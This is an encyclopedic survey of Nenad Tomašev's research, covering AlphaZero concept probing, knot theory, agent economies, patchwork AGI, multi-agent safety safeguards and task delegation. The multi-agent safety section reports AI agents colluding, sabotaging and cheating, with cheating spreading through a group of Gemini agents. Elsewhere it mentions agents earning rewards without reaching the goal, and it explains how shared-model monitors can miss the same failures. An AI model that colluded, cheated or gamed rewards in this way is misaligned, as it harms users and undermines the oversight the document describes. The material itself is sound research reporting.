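Openings appeared in a quite different order in AlphaZero's training than in human history. Nearly all of the 135 recorded games from before 1800 begin by moving the king's pawn two squares. Players gradually adopted other first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 equally likely and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured this with entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally popular moves. That number rose from about 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century for people, and fell from 20 to between 7 and 8 for AlphaZero. The opposite trends are clear, but the final figures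 aren't directly comparable because AlphaZero's training deliberately includes some random moves.

Chance also affected which moves the network preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs ended up strongly preferring the Berlin Defence, and the other two preferred the more traditional reply. Human players had long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik used it successfully against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match.

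### Whether the network uses the concepts

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information to choose moves. The probe may also have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues accept both points, writing that testing on new positions shows that the relationship is reliable but can't show that the network is computing the concept.

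The usual way to test for causation is to change one thing and observe the effect, but chess concepts are difficult to separate. If a queen is shielding its king from an attacking piece, for example, nobody can remove the threat to the queen without also changing the king's situation. Researchers could instead alter the numbers inside the network, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this might put it in a state that never occurs in real play and make its output meaningless. The final version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still describes the method as showing correlation and not causation.

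In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later used puzzles grouped by strategic theme to find a direction in the network's numbers for each theme, then shifted the numbers slightly in that direction. AlphaZero's network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The improvement was greatest for the directions that had best identified their theme in earlier tests. This is direct evidence that the network can use such concepts to choose moves, but only for the themes they tested, not for everything McGrath's probes could detect.

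### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. Lisa Schut, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who did the work at DeepMind, led an attempt to find new ones and teach them to people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the final version of the method.

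They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas learned late in training. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the layer's output after t moves of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is its output after t moves of a worse one. The weights v therefore represent something that the preferred continuation has more of throughout. Reversing the condition finds things that the preferred continuation has less of.

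Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. "New" means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so some player may have had the same idea before.

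The four participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all grandmasters who have held world titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous:

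| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop so that Black will push a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster studying this concept would have put it immediately. The pawn move justifies the apparent waste of time because it weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

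Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but these results imply one of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

The grandmaster study also had no comparison group. When Schut and colleagues taught the early version of AlphaZero, they checked that studying a concept helped more than studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not do this with the grandmasters, who may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. A comparison group that studied equally surprising AlphaZero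 moves unrelated to the tested concepts would help show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts.

Tomašev also worked on giving language models some of AlphaZero's ability to plan. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), he and his colleagues trained a model to keep track of the board and choose legal moves. They combined the model with a separate search program in one approach and trained it to write out its own search in the other.

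### Patterns in knots

In mathematics, Tomašev and his co-authors used a network to suggest where people should look for a theorem. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), which he wrote with Alex Davies and others, includes a study of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. The researchers suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds, so they trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network predicted the signature far better than chance, and most of its success depended on three of the inputs.

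The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is roughly twice the signature. In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), Davies, Tomašev and the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby proved a limit on how far the slope can be from twice the signature. The network showed that a relationship existed and which quantities to examine, and people worked out the formula and the proof. By 2026, AI systems were also producing complete proofs of major open problems.

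Tomašev, Juhász, Lackenby and others returned to knots in *The unknotting number, hard unknot diagrams, and reinforcement learning* (2024). The unknotting number is the fewest times one strand must pass through another to turn a knot into a plain loop. It is hard to calculate, and was unknown for 660 of the 2,978 knots with at most 12 crossings. The researchers trained a program by trial and error to find short sequences of passes that undo a knot. The length of any successful sequence is an upper limit on the unknotting number, and if a separate argument shows that fewer passes can't work, the number is known exactly.

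They also obtained values for 43 of the unsolved knots by assuming that when two knots are joined, the unknotting number of the result is the sum of theirs. Mark Brittenham and Susan Hermiller have since disproved that assumption, so those 43 values need another proof. *RL unknotter, hard unknots and unknotting number* (2026) reports further counterexamples, developed from what a trained program found. They include two infinite families of knots with unknotting number three. Joining any of these knots to the figure-eight knot, which needs one change by itself, gives a knot that still needs only three.

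## Economies of AI agents and the safety of groups of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited supervision by taking actions such as buying, booking or running software. Most current agents consist of a language model and an ordinary program that keeps the model running and on task. In 2024 Tomašev co-wrote *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, whose first author was Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. Few such assistants were in use at the time, but Axios reported that they "may ultimately interact with each other" (*Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*, 2024).

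Tomašev has since been first author of three papers on that interaction, all with Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind. The papers cover how agents might trade, what could go wrong when many of them work together, and how one agent should hand a task to another. All three offer arguments and designs but no experiments, so most of the evidence for or against them comes from other people's work.

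### Sandbox economies and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Gabriel and Joel Leibo, also of Google DeepMind, were among the co-authors. The paper presents its ideas as personal views, not necessarily the positions of the co-authors' employers.

Economies of AI agents can be planned or arise spontaneously. They also differ in permeability, which is how much the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other.

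| Origin | Permeability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Low | Researchers let agents trade with play money in a closed test market |
| Planned | High | Agents run the energy grid of a university campus in a supervised trial |
| Spontaneous | Low | Agents begin swapping computing time, but people find it hard to trade with them |
| Spontaneous | High | Personal assistants buy and sell in the same markets as people |

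A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because nothing it produced would reach anyone. Its designers therefore have to choose how much to let through and by what route. Agents could, for example, have their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash in the agent markets would then spread more slowly to the human economy.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that somebody should design the markets in which AI agents trade before those markets grow. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people can't check each one as it happens. Companies are already releasing agents and the protocols that connect them, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a change of course, this will produce an unplanned economy that is open to the human one. Failures among agents would then cost people money, and people with weaker agents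 would get worse deals.

The main precedent Tomašev and colleagues cite is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden, severe stock market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. It shows that programs reacting to one another can cause damage before anyone intervenes. But those programs were far simpler than current agents and traded in one kind of market, so the crash provides little evidence about how likely a similar failure is elsewhere. To support their point about unequal agents, they cite a preliminary study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They fear a loop in which rich people buy better agents, which make them richer.

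Even if everyone accepted the argument, many companies and governments would have to act together to limit permeability, because none of them controls it alone. A bank that refused to deal with agents might lose customers to one that accepted them, and the economy would stay open. This is a large part of why the unplanned outcome is the default. The paper recommends small supervised trials, since theory can't show whether the proposed markets would work.

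### An auction with equal money

Suppose two people's AI assistants are both trying to book the same holiday flat. One user cares a lot about being near the beach and the other cares less. The second user's assistant could give up the flat in return for some agent currency, then spend it later on something its user wants more. This lets agents settle a conflict by how much each user cares, but it favours whoever starts with the most currency.

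Tomašev and colleagues borrow a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of agent currency, and the agents bid on shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The outcome is fair if nobody would prefer another person's resources and leftover currency to their own, which is Dworkin's envy test.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 units of money, which their AI agents bid on a shared supply of 100 hours of computing time and 100 searches of a paid database. An hour is worth three points to Ana and a search one point, while Ben's values are the reverse. The market divides each resource in proportion to the money bid on it. If each agent bids everything on the resource its user values more, Ana gets all the hours and Ben all the searches. Each then has 300 points, compared with 200 if they had split both resources equally. Neither would prefer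 the other's share, because Ana would get only 100 points from Ben's searches and Ben only 100 from Ana's hours.

Suppose Ben's agent is now a more skilful bidder and predicts that Ana's agent will bid nothing on searches. It bids 1 unit on searches and still gets all 100, then bids its other 99 units on computing time and gets 99/199 of the hours, or about 50. Ben ends up with about 350 points and Ana with about 151. Ben's resources would be worth about 249 points to Ana, so the result fails the envy test even though both users started with the same money. Ana's agent could bid on searches in a second round, but only if it worked out what had happened in the first.

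Equal currency reduces the advantage of wealth, but Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may still bid more effectively or get more out of the same resources. They also concede that the auction ignores people who have no agent or don't want one to represent them.

The scheme also has to count people correctly, because someone who posed as 100 users would collect 100 allowances. The proposed safeguard is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different person. Existing systems scan irises or have verified people vouch for others. These methods are a problem for people who want to stay anonymous. Tomašev also raised this concern in his earlier work on groups whose membership isn't recorded.

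### Missions, credit and credentials

Agent markets could also serve public goals. In a mission economy, an idea associated with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, governments shape markets around a goal such as cutting pollution. In the agent version, agents would earn currency for work towards the goal once software had checked the results.

Mission policies have yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Critics say they oversimplify problems, rely too much on top-down direction, include too few groups in decisions, favour chosen companies and cause unintended harm. An environmental mission might, for instance, hold back growth in poorer countries. In response, Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that agents may be easier to steer than people, whose motives are more complicated. Most of the criticisms would still apply, since steering agents more easily doesn't improve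 a badly chosen mission. An agent may also find a way to earn the reward without achieving the goal.

A related problem is how to credit each agent for its work. If one agent answers a user's question with the help of three others, the user sees only the first. The proposed system would pass payment back along the chain of agents according to how useful each contribution was. This would encourage agents to specialise, but usefulness is hard to measure, and the paper gives no formula for it.

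Agents would carry digital credentials so that strangers could trust them. A marketplace could sign a certificate stating that a seller has completed its past transactions, and a buyer's agent could verify the signature. The certificate is useful only to the extent that the buyer trusts whoever issued it. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *SoK*, a survey of the infrastructure for open agent markets, that registration can confirm who a provider is without showing that it can do the job.

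### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. Eric Drexler proposed a similar idea in 2019, that many limited AI services working together could provide superintelligent abilities.

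In the paper's example, four AI agents produce a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to find company filings and market news. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if none of the four could do so alone.

The reasons to expect this on a larger scale are mainly economic. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and someone then builds software to route work between them. The network grows faster when connecting agents costs less, as it does with common protocols. The network could suddenly gain general ability if somebody introduced a much better system for distributing tasks.

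The hypothesis also depends on single models remaining uneven in ability. Tomašev and colleagues cited a finding that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, a limit that newer models have far exceeded. If a single model becomes general first, AGI won't begin as a patchwork. They answered that several such models would still interact, so people would need ways to govern the group either way.

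Evidence is mixed on whether groups of agents combine their skills. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites more than 1,600 runs of a test in which agents could solve each task only by coordinating. The agents exchanged many messages but often failed to turn them into a correct joint answer, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests a reason. Agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting equals. The financial report needed only the first, easier kind of cooperation, while a whole economy would need both.

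In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Tomašev's Google colleagues Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also expect that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. The idea therefore has support within the company, but their agreement isn't independent evidence for it.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

A developer who tested agents A to D separately would find that none could write the financial report. A dangerous ability spread across several agents would be just as easy to miss, especially if different companies owned the agents and nobody tested them together.

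Harmful behaviour can also arise between agents that each seem acceptable. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating, so customers can pay more even if no program breaks a rule against collusion. In experiments with groups of its Claude models, Anthropic found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to serious failures. Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that cheating spread among 100 Gemini agents within 27 minutes, and that a quarter of the group raised the alarm. These results support the claim that groups need their own tests, whether or not the group amounts to AGI.

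Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards:

- **Market design** would limit the channels between agents and the outside world, tie each agent to a legal owner and slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal. It could also charge for harm to others. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% identical to existing entries would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone's searches worse.
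- **Baseline safety** would require each agent to meet minimum standards before it could trade. People would need a reliable way to stop it, along with any work it had passed to other agents.
- **Monitoring** would look for sudden jumps in what a group can do and for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely. Human investigators would have the power to intervene.
- **Regulation** would cover liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power and agreements between countries. A group of agents could be liable as a single body, much as a company is.

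The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four misses one dangerous event in ten. If their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same events, one in ten still does. Sun and colleagues warn that agents often share models, prompts and tools and so make the same mistakes. Automated monitors built on the same model as the agents they watch could have this weakness, and adding more of them would add little protection.

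Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The paper proposes a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, accepts the patchwork hypothesis and this concern about cost, but wants the system to enforce safety so that no participant can save money by skipping it. Separate bodies would set the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. Ruan's employer, the NetX Foundation, is developing a blockchain platform with its own token for this purpose, and Ruan's case study is an untested design. Even a well-run market of this kind could lose business to one with laxer rules, so Tomašev and colleagues want countries to agree on common standards.

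A company or a powerful group of agents might take control of the central bodies that enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that many of their measures do not yet exist in a usable form. Heaven, in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*, reported in June 2026 that Google DeepMind and several partners had announced a $10 million fund for research on the problem.

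### Handing over a task

Both an agent market and a patchwork AGI depend on agents delegating work to one another. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this requires transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts.

Before handing over a task, an agent should consider how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily someone can check it. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone. If a task is too hard to check, the agent should keep dividing it until each part can be tested, for example by running code on trial inputs. The agent and the worker then agree on the price, the deadline, the form of progress reports, the handling of private data and what happens if either withdraws. The worker gets access only to what its part requires. For small, safe tasks, these steps would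 take more effort than the work is worth, so agents could skip them.

This procedure suits coding better than tasks such as logo design, where success is a matter of taste. For those tasks, the paper proposes human judgement, repeated feedback and a process for settling disputes. Dividing a task can also hide problems, because parts that each pass their own test may not fit together.

Suppose a user's assistant A hires agent B to prepare a financial report, and B hires C to extract the figures. C gets the revenue wrong, and the user loses money. A has no contract with C, so A holds B responsible, and B makes its own claim against C. B must check C's work and send A a signed record of the check. A then has to judge whether B is good at checking, which is easier than inspecting every agent further down the chain.

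Long chains are still risky. If each handover preserves the user's intention 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, five handovers preserve it only about 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks". At set points, an agent must either accept responsibility for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent without money can't compensate anyone, so its acceptance of responsibility is meaningful only if an owner or insurer would pay. The requirement in *Distributional AGI Safety* that every agent have an identified legal owner would help.

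Asking a person for approval isn't always a remedy either, because someone who receives too many requests will start approving them without reading. The paper also warns against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is put in the chain to take the blame but has no real control. It suggests letting routine work through and asking for a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. People also need practice to judge the work well, so agents should sometimes give them tasks that a machine could do more cheaply.

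Current protocols cover only parts of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data but has no rules on liability or reputation. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find each other and report progress, but it accepts a task as complete without further proof. AP2, a payment protocol, records that an agent had permission to spend money but doesn't check what the money bought.

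Sun and colleagues found the same gap when they examined 12 systems and standards for open agent markets, some of them still drafts or prototypes. In a typical transaction, a buyer locks money in escrow, a provider delivers the work, an evaluator approves it and the escrow pays out. None of the 12 fully ensured that approved work met the agreed requirements. Seven did so in part or under extra conditions, and five did not. An escrow can therefore work as designed and still pay for bad work, because payment depends on the evaluator's approval rather than on the quality of the work.

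In 840 matched test runs, Sun and colleagues found cases of the opposite failure, in which good work wasn't accepted or the system ignored valid evidence. They left out closed platforms, where one company controls the whole process and may check more thoroughly. Their results support the diagnosis in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, but the researchers didn't test all the remedies it proposes.

Better checking would also cost more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, leaving poorer users to rely on unchecked work. They propose a minimum standard for everyone and compulsory checks for tasks such as payments and handling health data, but they don't estimate what either would cost.
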